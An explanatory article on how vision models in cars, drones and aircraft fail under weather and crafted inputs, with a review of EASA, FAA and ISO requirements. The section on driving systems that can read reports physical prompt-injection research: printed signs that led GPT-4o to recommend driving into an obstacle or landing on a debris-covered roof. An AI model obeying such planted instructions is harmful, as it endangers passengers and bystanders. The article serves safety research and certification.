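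That has since changed. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), who built DINOv2, reported a score of about 28 for their largest model. But the benchmark adds weather effects to existing photographs. Its fog does not thicken with distance, for example, so a distant sign fades no more than a near one. This matters on a real road, where a vehicle needs to read distant signs early.

### Five detectors approaching a stop sign

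In February 2026, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST tested weather and distance together in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They simulated a car driving towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour and used five object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object they find in a picture and give it a label with a confidence between 0 and 1. The detectors were YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR, all trained on the same general collection of photographs.

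They first worked out how early the car has to recognise the sign. With speed s in kilometres per hour, reaction time r in seconds and road friction f, the stopping distance in metres is

s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f).

For a one-second reaction time on dry asphalt, this gives a stopping distance of just under 26 metres, and the experiments used 25.55. The score at each point of the approach was the mean of the five detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present, with anything below 0.20 counted as zero. The perception passed if this score had reached 0.75 by the stopping distance and did not fall below 0.75 afterwards.

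Sensitivity here is the standard deviation of the five detectors' confidences, so it measures how much they disagree. It differs from stability because it compares several models on the same picture. Low disagreement can also mean that all five detectors missed the sign.

The first set of experiments had 972 scenarios. Cloud, rain, fog, the sun's direction and its height each took three values, and the sign was either in plain view or hidden to one of three degrees. Fog and a low sun had the largest effect, and disagreement peaked when they occurred together. The second set added 1,056 scenarios with harsher weather, more obstacles and altered signs.

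| Scenario | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence stays above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in plain view, clear weather | above 0.75 | well before 25.55 m |
| Parked ambulance partly hides sign, clear weather | about 0 | under 14 m |
| Tree partly hides sign, heavy rain, 57% fog, low sun | about 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear weather | about 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun glare | about 0.40 | about 8 m |
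| Altered sign, 71% fog, low sun | about 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

The altered sign differed from the original in contrast, texture and colour. The paper does not describe computing these changes against the five detectors, so the alteration resembles vandalism more than a crafted adversarial example. In clear weather, confidence in this sign fluctuated as the car approached, from 0.65 at 35 metres to 0.15 at 32, 0.70 at 23 and 0.42 at 17. A planner that started braking at 23 metres might have released the brakes a moment later.

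In fog and low light, even the early detections disappeared, and the detectors gave the altered sign almost no confidence until the car was too close to stop. It is hard to tell how much the alteration contributed, because none of the case studies tested an intact sign in the same fog and light. The nearest comparison is the sign behind the tree, which reached a confidence of 0.70 in somewhat thinner fog and much heavier rain. This suggests the alteration mattered a good deal.

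The glare result is weaker evidence. Confidence at the stopping distance was the same with and without glare. The "glare" scenario also places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which counts as night elsewhere in the same paper.

If anything, the rain test was too lenient, because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance in every simulated scenario. Their formula gives a stopping distance of 50.7 metres on wet asphalt, so a car in heavy rain would have to recognise the sign from about twice as far away as the test required.

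They also drove a real vehicle towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 miles per hour, confidence was high from 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign until after the car had passed its stopping distance of 19 metres. These two runs confirm that confidence can drop suddenly on a real road, but they tested a blocked view, not weather. The simulator's weather is simplified and its images have no motion blur. The detectors were general-purpose and used only a camera, so the results do not describe any vehicle on sale.

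### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

An ongoing investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, provides field evidence about a system on sale, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to sense the road and requires the driver to supervise. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021.

NHTSA opened a case in October 2024 with four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). By the time the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a deeper second phase, in March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists six more incidents for analysis.

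The alleged defect is in a runtime monitor, a component that watches a model in operation and flags when it should not be trusted. Tesla's monitor is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see well and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

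Tesla started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla itself concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The agency is also concerned about the updated version.

The nine crashes alone do not give a failure rate. NHTSA believes the true number may be higher, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for similar crashes. How many miles FSD has driven in fog or glare without incident is also unknown, as is how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for monthly mileage and for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances could be compared with stopping distances, as the NIST group did in simulation. The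 letter also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

The investigation was still open in the autumn. An October timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) lists no outcome after the March upgrade, and the agency had not announced a recall or a closure by early December.

### Does stability against one kind of change carry over to the other?

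Stability under natural changes does not imply stability under crafted ones, or the reverse, because neither set of changes contains the other. Suppose fog replaces 30% of the light from each point with a grey of brightness 200. A dark pixel value of 20 then becomes 74, a change of 54 steps, so a guarantee for changes of up to 8 steps does not cover this fog. Shifting the image by one pixel can change a value even more at the edge of a white road marking. This fog varies only in thickness, so a tester can cover the full range in small increments. But an attacker who may change each of 150,528 values by up to 8 steps can build patterns that no weather produces.

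Robustness to crafted attacks and robustness to ordinary changes might still improve together in practice, if both kinds of flip had the same cause. There is some support for this. Ford and colleagues used a flat-boundary calculation to link errors in random noise to nearby adversarial examples, and argued that developers should work on both problems at once. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against crafted attacks made networks more stable under ordinary perturbations, even though attackers had already broken it.

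Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on corrupted photographs. Adversarial training improved performance on corruptions that consist mainly of fine detail, such as noise, but worsened it on those that alter broad areas of the picture, such as fog and loss of contrast. A plausible reason is that adversarially trained networks rely less on faint, fine patterns and more on coarse ones, which fog washes out. This is a problem for road vehicles and aircraft because fog is one of the conditions their developers most need to handle.

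Engstrom and colleagues likewise found that networks trained to resist small pixel changes remained vulnerable to rotations and shifts.

A classifier made stable under one kind of shift can still be unstable under another. Michaeli and Soudry tested an earlier repair that makes a transformer perfectly stable under whole-pixel, wrap-around shifts. When they shifted the picture by fractions of a pixel instead, the smaller of their two networks changed its label 12.5% of the time. AFC is guaranteed to be stable under wrap-around shifts, but in Shifman and Weiss's tests, the worst realistic one-pixel shift still flipped 2.7% of its labels.

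Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made the broadest comparison in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, including computer-made corruptions and adversarial examples, often gave little or no benefit on photographs that differed naturally from the training set. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped somewhat. Most of these results come from networks built before 2021, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones. A developer would have to test a network in fog before claiming that its protection against adversarial examples also covers fog.

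## Can crafted objects fool cameras in the real world?

Most laboratory attacks edit the image file, so the network receives exactly the pixel values the attacker chose. Someone who wants to fool a passing car has to change an object in the scene instead and let the car's camera photograph it. Researchers have fooled image classifiers this way since 2016. But when one team tried three published attacks on four commercially available cars, the attacks failed in nearly all of the tests.

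### From the object to the camera

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe what can make a physical attack fail. As a car approaches a road sign, the camera's distance and angle to it change constantly, and the light may change too. The attacker can alter the surface of the sign but not the background. Printers cannot produce every colour, and they reproduce the others with some error. A camera may not register a change of one or two brightness steps, so physical attacks are usually visible, and attackers disguise them as graffiti or advertising. The car also takes many pictures on its way to the sign and may act only on what most of them show.

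Attackers deal with this variation by gathering a sample of views, some photographed and some simulated, and searching for the single pattern that fools the model best on average across them. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. The pattern is usually less effective in any one view than a pattern made for that view, but it keeps working when the view changes.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off with misleading signs meant to make a drone's AI model choose an unsafe rooftop to land on. Signs each made for one image worked on 84% of the images they were made for but on only 48% of new ones. A sign made for several images worked on 73% of them and on 71% of new ones.

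### Stickers, patches and light

Early results conflicted. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues were the first to demonstrate a physical attack, using a phone camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that a second group soon argued that such attacks would not survive realistic changes of view, and that others then built attacks that did.

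The best-known crafted objects are the stop signs of Eykholt and colleagues. They trained two classifiers, one on US road signs and one on German signs with US stop signs added, and tried to alter a stop sign so that each would classify it as a speed limit sign. For the stationary test, they photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by test, they filmed it with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame.

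| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | no result given |

Each figure is the share of pictures that the classifier labeled as the speed limit the attackers had chosen. Some of these successes were narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the US classifier gave the stickered sign a confidence of 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for "stop".

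The attackers had advantages they would lack on a road. They had full access to the classifiers, which they had built themselves, and they cropped the sign out of every picture by hand. With looser, partly random cropping, the stickers produced the chosen speed limit in only 70% of pictures for the US classifier and 60% for the German one. The US classifier still gave a wrong label in 90% of pictures and the German one in 100%, which is also a safety problem.

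A car's software uses an object detector to find a sign before reading it. A critical reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), argued that the attack did not yet work on standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported an improved version that attacked detectors too.

A patch is a visible pattern that covers only part of the scene. Brown and colleagues showed in 2017 that a printed patch could reliably fool image classifiers. The attacker does not have to touch the object being photographed. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, for example, the pattern is a set of dots on a sticker attached to the camera.

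Light can also make a camera misread a sign. *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways* (Laskov, 2026) cites a review by security researchers Sandeep Gupta and Roberto Passerone, whose examples include a flashlight that makes a 30 km/h sign look like an 80 km/h sign to the camera. A beam leaves nothing for an investigator to find, but it must be bright enough to show up in daylight.

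Crafted objects can distort distance estimates as well as labels. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black and white stripes can make an autonomous vehicle or robot misjudge how far away an obstacle is. A system with two cameras calculates distance by matching the same point in both pictures, and a repeating pattern creates several plausible matches.

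### Four cars on a rooftop

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. Later attempts on real cars each covered only one vehicle model, so it was unclear whether the attacks worked on cars in general. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

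They borrowed or rented four cars from a list of five: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. By agreement with the manufacturers, they did not reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car. They reproduced three published sticker attacks, one of them a later version of Eykholt and colleagues' method, and aimed to stop the car from displaying a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. The cars' software is secret, so they designed the stickers to fool two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They tested each car with six stickers per sign, one for each combination of attack and detector, and drove past each sticker three times.

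| Car | Sign | Remembers a sign after it disappears | Stickers that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed, for a success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers was 51.6%, but they had measured transfer mostly between academic models. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although it had worked on an unnamed commercial car in its original paper. Poor reproduction probably doesn't explain the failures, because the reproduced attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed for.

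Both stickers hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs, although one of the methods had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. A commercial car can therefore be easier to fool than an academic model. Whether a missed stop sign leads to a crash also depends on the driver and the rest of the vehicle.

With only three runs per sticker, an attack that works half the time would fail every run in one case out of eight, so some of the zeros in the table may come from attacks with a moderate success rate. Still, the 84 failed runs together make it unlikely that these attacks work on most of the cars tested. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because it counts every car sold by all five brands, when they tested one model from each of four.

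### How memory helps one attack and hinders another

Wang and colleagues investigated why the cars were so hard to fool. They parked each car in front of a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Every time, cars 2, 3 and 4 still responded as if the sign were there, because they kept its type and position in memory until they had driven past. Car 1 did not.

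This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the car needs to recognise it only once during the approach. It makes it easier to fake one, because a single false detection is enough. Suppose the car has m separate chances to recognise and store a sign, and the attack succeeds at each chance with probability p. If the chances are independent, the attacker hides a real sign with probability

p^m

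and makes the car store a fake one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 0.5 and five chances, hiding works 3.1% of the time and faking 96.9%.

The chances are probably not independent, since a sticker that works at one moment is likely to work at the next, so the real gap may be smaller. But hiding a sign from a car with memory still requires success at every distance. On a detector that the attackers knew fully, the Eykholt stickers hid the sign in nearly all frames beyond 20 metres but only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. If the car can store a sign within that short stretch, the stickers will fail in at least 90% of approaches. The average over all distances, 56.8%, therefore greatly overstates the danger to such a car.

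Wang and colleagues used printed signs and public detectors to estimate how memory affects two attacks from the same earlier paper. When the attacker did not know the detector, hiding a sign would succeed in about 12% of approaches and faking one in about 64%. Memory makes faking easier, but the study has no commercial result for that attack because they did not test fake signs on the four cars.

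Memory cannot fully explain why the stickers failed, because Car 1 has none and resisted all six, and the only car they fooled has it. The test speed may also have helped the cars. The team drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, so a 50-metre approach takes about 22 seconds. At 30 miles per hour it would take less than 4, giving the car far fewer chances to recognise the sign.

### Driving systems that can read

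A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and answers in text. Developers use these models to decide what experimental cars, drones and robots should do next, hoping the models will handle situations missing from the training data. Because these models can read, an attacker can try simply writing an instruction on a sign.

Burbano and colleagues tested this on a small robotic car with another vehicle in its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in about 4% of pictures. With a printed sign on the obstacle, it did so in 88%, and with the sign beside the route, in 93%. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the obstacle and 42% with it beside the route. One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned a possible collision but still recommended proceeding because of the sign. In a simulated flight, a sign on a debris-covered roof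 diverted a drone to that roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone had always chosen the clear roof.

The wording on the signs mattered a great deal. In the landing images, signs with poorly chosen words worked on GPT-4o only 6% of the time, compared with 73% for the full method. This suggests that the model was not simply confused by an extra object, a possibility the comparison pictures left open because they contained no sign. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related attack that requires neither access to the model nor knowledge of what its user has asked.

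Plain notes are less effective. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed 20 different printed notes, one at a time, on a table where a robot arm was meant to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They showed three models photographs of the table and asked for a plan, but no robot carried out the plans. The plan did what the attacker wanted in 27.0% of trials for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Spelling out the sorting rule in the robot's instructions did not protect it. For Gemini, the attack succeeded in 41.2% of trials with the full rule and 21.3% with a short command.

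In this test, a warning to ignore text in the scene stopped 75% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and masking all text before the image reached the model stopped all of them. But masking is a poor choice for road vehicles, which have to read signs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

Patches without text can also fool models that read text. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in a driving simulator. Three driving systems built on vision-language models recommended the attacker's dangerous action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without the patch, they made inappropriate recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. The failures lasted six to eight consecutive frames,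 with half a second between frames, so a vote over three to five frames would not have caught them.

The same group's *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that patches transfer between the three systems, so a manufacturer cannot rely on an unusual design for protection. Neither result was tested with a printed patch. The comparative study also simulated little variation in viewing conditions, changing brightness by at most 10% during patch design. Experience with commercial sign readers suggests that success rates would be lower on a real road.

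Vision-language models are more exposed than ordinary sign classifiers in at least one respect, because they can follow an attacker's written instructions. A classifier with a fixed list of road signs can mislabel a handwritten notice but cannot follow it. It is unclear which kind of system is more vulnerable to patches. Burbano and colleagues argue that patches are harder to use against systems that plan in text, but this fits poorly with the high success rates in the simulator. None of these studies tested the same patch on both kinds of system in the same scene.

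A stability requirement cannot solve the problem of misleading text, because a car's output should change in response to some signs, such as one a road worker holds up to stop traffic. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation, since it cannot check who wrote a sign on a public street.

### Attacks outside research

The clearest attempts to fool vision models outside research come from the war in Ukraine. In June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military trucks painted in black and white patterns. Experts interviewed in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* believe the paint is meant to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones by making the trucks look unlike the pictures it was trained on. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin expects any one design to work only until Ukrainian developers retrain their model, after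 which the painters could change the pattern again. Photographs of a second, swirling design suggest this may already be happening.

Nobody has published a measurement of how well the paint on Russia's trucks works, or evidence that anyone designed the patterns against a particular model. The patterns may be ordinary camouflage aimed at computer vision. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) notes that the paint makes the trucks easier for human drone pilots to see and does nothing against thermal cameras.

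Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) reported a civilian case from August 2026 in which surveillance cameras made by Flock did not recognise a Toyota as a car after a hacker covered it in a patterned wrap. The failure affects what the cameras record but not how any vehicle moves.

None of these accounts describes a crash that a crafted object caused. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, an article for the motoring site The Drive, Ismail (2026) judged that the misleading signs were not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. The Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating involved glare, fog and dust. However, an attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, because stickers can pass for vandalism and investigators may not examine a sign closely if the car appears to have missed it.

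## What do safety rules require on stability?

Aviation has the most explicit requirements on stability, but they are not yet law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published them as guidance in March 2024 and proposed the first regulation based on that guidance in November 2025. Standards for road vehicles leave more to the developer.

### Why the existing software rules do not fit

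Developers of airborne software normally follow a standard called DO-178C, or ED-12C in Europe. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis prepared with Leonardo Helicopters, describes how developers write requirements, turn them into code, trace the code back to the requirements and verify it against them. This process gives them evidence that the code does what it should and nothing else.

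If a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 200 feet with its landing gear up, an auditor can find the line of code that compares the altitude with 200, and a tester can try 199 and 201. A network that recognises runways has no such line. The four-pixel classifier above multiplies its third pixel by 2.1 when it calculates the score for "dog", but nobody can name a requirement that this number fulfils, because it only has an effect together with the other weights.

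The usual check on how thorough the tests are also fails. Developers of conventional software measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If no test runs a piece of code, a test may be missing, or the code may do something that nobody asked for. But every neuron in a network helps to some degree to process every input, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The four-pixel classifier, for example, performs the same 12 multiplications for every picture, whether its answer is right or wrong.

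Regulators and industry have responded with learning assurance. The developer still writes requirements for the learned component as a whole, such as how often it must find the runway, but the evidence comes from controlling the data and training and from measuring the finished model's behaviour. Under EASA's definition, this evidence must show that the component meets its requirements and is sufficiently general and robust. The developer has to check how the network responds to images slightly different from the test images, because nobody can tell this from the weights.

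Developers first train a model and verify it, usually on powerful computers on the ground. They then convert it into software or hardware for the aircraft and verify it again.

### EASA's objectives

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024) lists numbered objectives, most with an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes the evidence the agency expects to accept. It covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with one (Level 2). These levels describe how the AI and the person divide the work, and are separate from the design assurance level (DAL). Meeting the objectives doesn't guarantee approval, but EASA can already apply them to individual projects, using a document that records how an applicant must deal with a novel issue.

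In the table, LM objectives concern the learning stage and IMP objectives the implementation stage.

| Objective | Subject | Changes or cases that EASA names |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Replaced, noisy or mislabelled training data; random starting weights; training settings |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Sensor noise and other anticipated fluctuations, across the whole ODD |
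| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model | Snow, fog and other adverse conditions; out-of-distribution inputs; "adversarial" cases |
| LM-16 | Completeness of the checks on the trained model | All pairs of ODD parameters for performance; the whole ODD for stability |
| IMP-09 | Stability of the installed model | As in LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the installed model | Adverse conditions; out-of-distribution inputs |

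In LM-11, unlike in the other objectives, "stability" means that training produces a similar model when developers replace some of the data or start from different random weights. Training can be stable in this sense and still produce networks whose classifications flip after small changes to the input. For example, if ten training runs all produce networks that rely on the same faint pixel patterns, the training is repeatable, but an attacker can fool all ten.

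LM-12 is the closest to stability as defined above. The applicant must verify that the trained model's output holds up under the fluctuations they anticipate in operation, in both ordinary and rare conditions. EASA gives sensor noise as an example. A crafted pattern is not a fluctuation of this kind, so an applicant could test with random noise alone. The fragile digit network of Szegedy and colleagues would have passed that test.

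LM-12 can still cover crafted changes if the applicant writes the requirement strictly. Suppose the applicant defines the fluctuation as any change of up to two brightness steps per pixel value and proves that the label stays the same under all such changes to an image. The proof then covers every pattern an attacker could build within that limit. EASA lets the applicant choose the size of the fluctuation, the tolerance on the output and the number of images to check.

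### Where crafted inputs appear

EASA mentions adversarial inputs as one kind of robustness test under objective LM-13. The applicant first tests adverse conditions inside the operational design domain (ODD), such as snow and fog for a camera. They then add out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the data the model was built for, and "adversarial" test cases.

EASA defines "adversarial" more broadly than machine-learning researchers do, as any test case that does not come from the requirements but may affect the component's expected behaviour. A strange reflection on a wet runway could qualify, although nobody crafted it and it changes many pixels by a large amount. EASA then uses the term in its narrower, usual sense when it suggests using optimisation tools to imitate an adversary searching for an input that fools the model. One such tool is mixed-integer linear programming, which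 can search exactly through the combinations of linear pieces that make up many neural networks.

EASA suggests that developers add the adversarial examples they find to the training data and retrain the model. This is a form of adversarial training, but LM-13 sets no minimum robust accuracy. An applicant who finds 50 adversarial examples and retrains on them has followed the suggestion, even if a new search would find 50 more. Whether EASA would accept that result depends on the requirements the two agree on.

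EASA calls formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, a promising means of compliance with LM-13, but notes that, given the state of research at the time, they appeared limited to local evaluations. LM-12 covers the whole ODD, so even 10,000 local proofs, each for a single image, would not meet it without a further argument.

A local proof establishes stability, so it could also serve as evidence for LM-12, although EASA does not mention formal methods there. People who apply the guidance do not use the terms consistently either. Dalla Corte defines robustness as both keeping the intended behaviour under abnormal or unknown inputs and giving an equivalent response near a given input, which combines LM-12 and LM-13.

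EASA expected to refine the means of compliance for LM-13 and IMP-10 with results from MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning. According to EASA (2026), the project worked on practical methods and tools for assessing robustness, generalisation and the completeness of data.

### How much of the ODD must the tests cover?

LM-16 concerns whether the applicant has finished verifying the trained model. For performance, the tests must cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Suppose a runway detector's ODD has ten parameters, such as visibility and the height of the sun, and the applicant divides each into five ranges. That makes about 9.8 million combinations, too many to test. But there are only 1,125 pairs of ranges from different parameters, and every test image covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen conditions can cover all the pairs. This method can miss a failure that occurs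 only when three conditions coincide, such as fog, a low sun and a wet runway.

For stability, LM-16 calls for coverage of the whole ODD without reducing it to pairs. This sounds stricter, but EASA does not define how to measure that coverage. An applicant could divide the ODD into the same ranges and test stability around a few images in each, or sample images at random and estimate how often the output flips. These approaches could give different conclusions about the same network.

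### The model that actually flies

An aircraft's computer may store numbers less precisely than the computer used for training. EASA allows developers to change the arithmetic if the model's behaviour and performance stay within agreed tolerances. Even slight rounding can affect stability. The four-pixel classifier above keeps the label "dog" under every change of up to 108 brightness steps per pixel. If an engineer rounds its weights and constants to the nearest eighth, an attacker can change the label to "cat" within the same limit. A stability proof for the original would then not hold for the installed version.

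Another objective, IMP-06, addresses this problem by requiring the applicant to list the properties that the conversion must preserve and verify that they were preserved. EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal ones. Under IMP-09, the applicant then repeats the LM-12 stability check on the installed model.

IMP-10 repeats the robustness check, but EASA's list of test cases no longer includes "adversarial" cases. The agency gives no reason. It may rely on IMP-06 to carry over the earlier results, but this works only if the applicant listed resistance to crafted inputs among the properties to preserve. Similarly, IMP-12, which covers the completeness of the later checks, repeats the coverage of parameter pairs for performance but omits the coverage of the whole ODD for stability.

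### From guidance to regulation

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI regulation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for comment. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal will connect these specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list areas from flight-crew licensing to air traffic management and aerodromes.

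According to EASA's description, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and prohibit a safety-related system from continuing to learn in operation. Developers would have to verify performance and robustness before deployment and monitor the system afterwards. The proposal also addresses how a system behaves on data from outside its intended operational domain. Neither this description nor the agency's 2026 overview singles out stability or crafted inputs, although the overview includes robustness testing.

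Comments closed in March 2026. As AVweb reported in September, EASA had not yet published its responses.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. At Level 3, the person responsible may be in a remote location or not present at all. This makes stability more important, because there may be no pilot to notice that a runway detection keeps appearing and disappearing. In early December, EASA's consultation page still offered only the proposed version, so Issue 02 remained the latest final version.

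The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has no equivalent list of objectives. It settles novel questions project by project, beginning with systems whose failure would have little effect. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should write requirements and provide evidence. One is sensitivity, or how much a model's output changes when its input changes slightly.

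Sensitivity is a suitable measure for models that output a quantity. If a runway detector's distance estimate moves by 20 metres when sensor noise changes the image, its sensitivity to that change is 20 metres. The applicant can require that it stay below 30 metres. A classifier's scores can change a lot without changing the label, so the applicant has to compare the sensitivity with the margin to tell whether the model is stable.

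### The unfinished industry standard

Regulations usually state what an applicant must achieve, and an industry standard describes an accepted way to do it. For conventional software, that standard is DO-178C in both the United States and Europe. For machine learning, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard together, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their joint committee was formed in 2019.

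According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue of the draft covers only supervised learning before deployment, and applicants cannot use it for anything above DAL C. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA also will not initially accept learned components that contain items at level A or B, and that an applicant cannot obtain a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. A detector whose failure could directly cause a catastrophe therefore cannot be approved under either document.

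The committee has also left information security out of the first issue, and in July 2025 it approved a separate subgroup on the subject. Developers can still test with crafted inputs, since a search for the worst case can reveal a fragile network whether or not anyone intends to attack it. But they will have to look elsewhere for guidance on who might attack the aircraft and which attacks to defend against.

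The presentation describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it also links safety to performance thresholds and acceptable error. So a model can count as correct and still make mistakes, as long as its requirements allow them. A single adversarial example would disqualify the model only if one of those requirements ruled it out.

The standard, ED-324, is late. The first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's European half, still listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The report on information security had the same status and target date, and the supporting material and use cases are due in mid-2027.

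The delay matters to EASA, which wants the standard in time for its rulemaking. The FAA objects on a more basic point, that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. For stability, it seems better to examine the finished model. Careful data management and repeatable training make some errors less likely, but developers can follow every step and still produce a network whose classifications flip when an image changes slightly. The argument for process rules is that no test can cover every image, so authorities also need reasons to trust the model's behavior on untested images.

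### Road vehicles and general AI standards

Car makers use several safety standards, which cover different causes of failure. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed processor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. A typical case is a camera that misses a stop sign in fog. ISO 21448 requires the developer to find the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, but it does not specify how large an image change a classifier must withstand.

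ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification that ranks below a full international standard, applies this approach to AI in road vehicles. Developers use it to derive safety requirements for an AI component from those of the vehicle, and to identify how the component's output might fall short. A flipped label is one such shortfall, so whether a project needs a stability requirement depends on how a flip would affect the vehicle.

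UL 4600, a 2020 US standard for autonomous products, is based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe. The standard lists many topics that the argument must cover but sets no pass marks for them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the documents that the aviation committee considered for its own standard.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys the methods. Part 2, the 2023 standard on formal methods, treats stability and sensitivity as separate properties and defines sensitivity much as the FAA does. Part 3, the draft on statistical methods, uses robustness in the wider sense given earlier. An aviation applicant could use Part 2 to structure a proof for LM-12, but would still have to justify the size of the input changes. Another draft,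 ISO/IEC 42119-3, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation for AI systems in general, and treats them as a complement to traditional testing.

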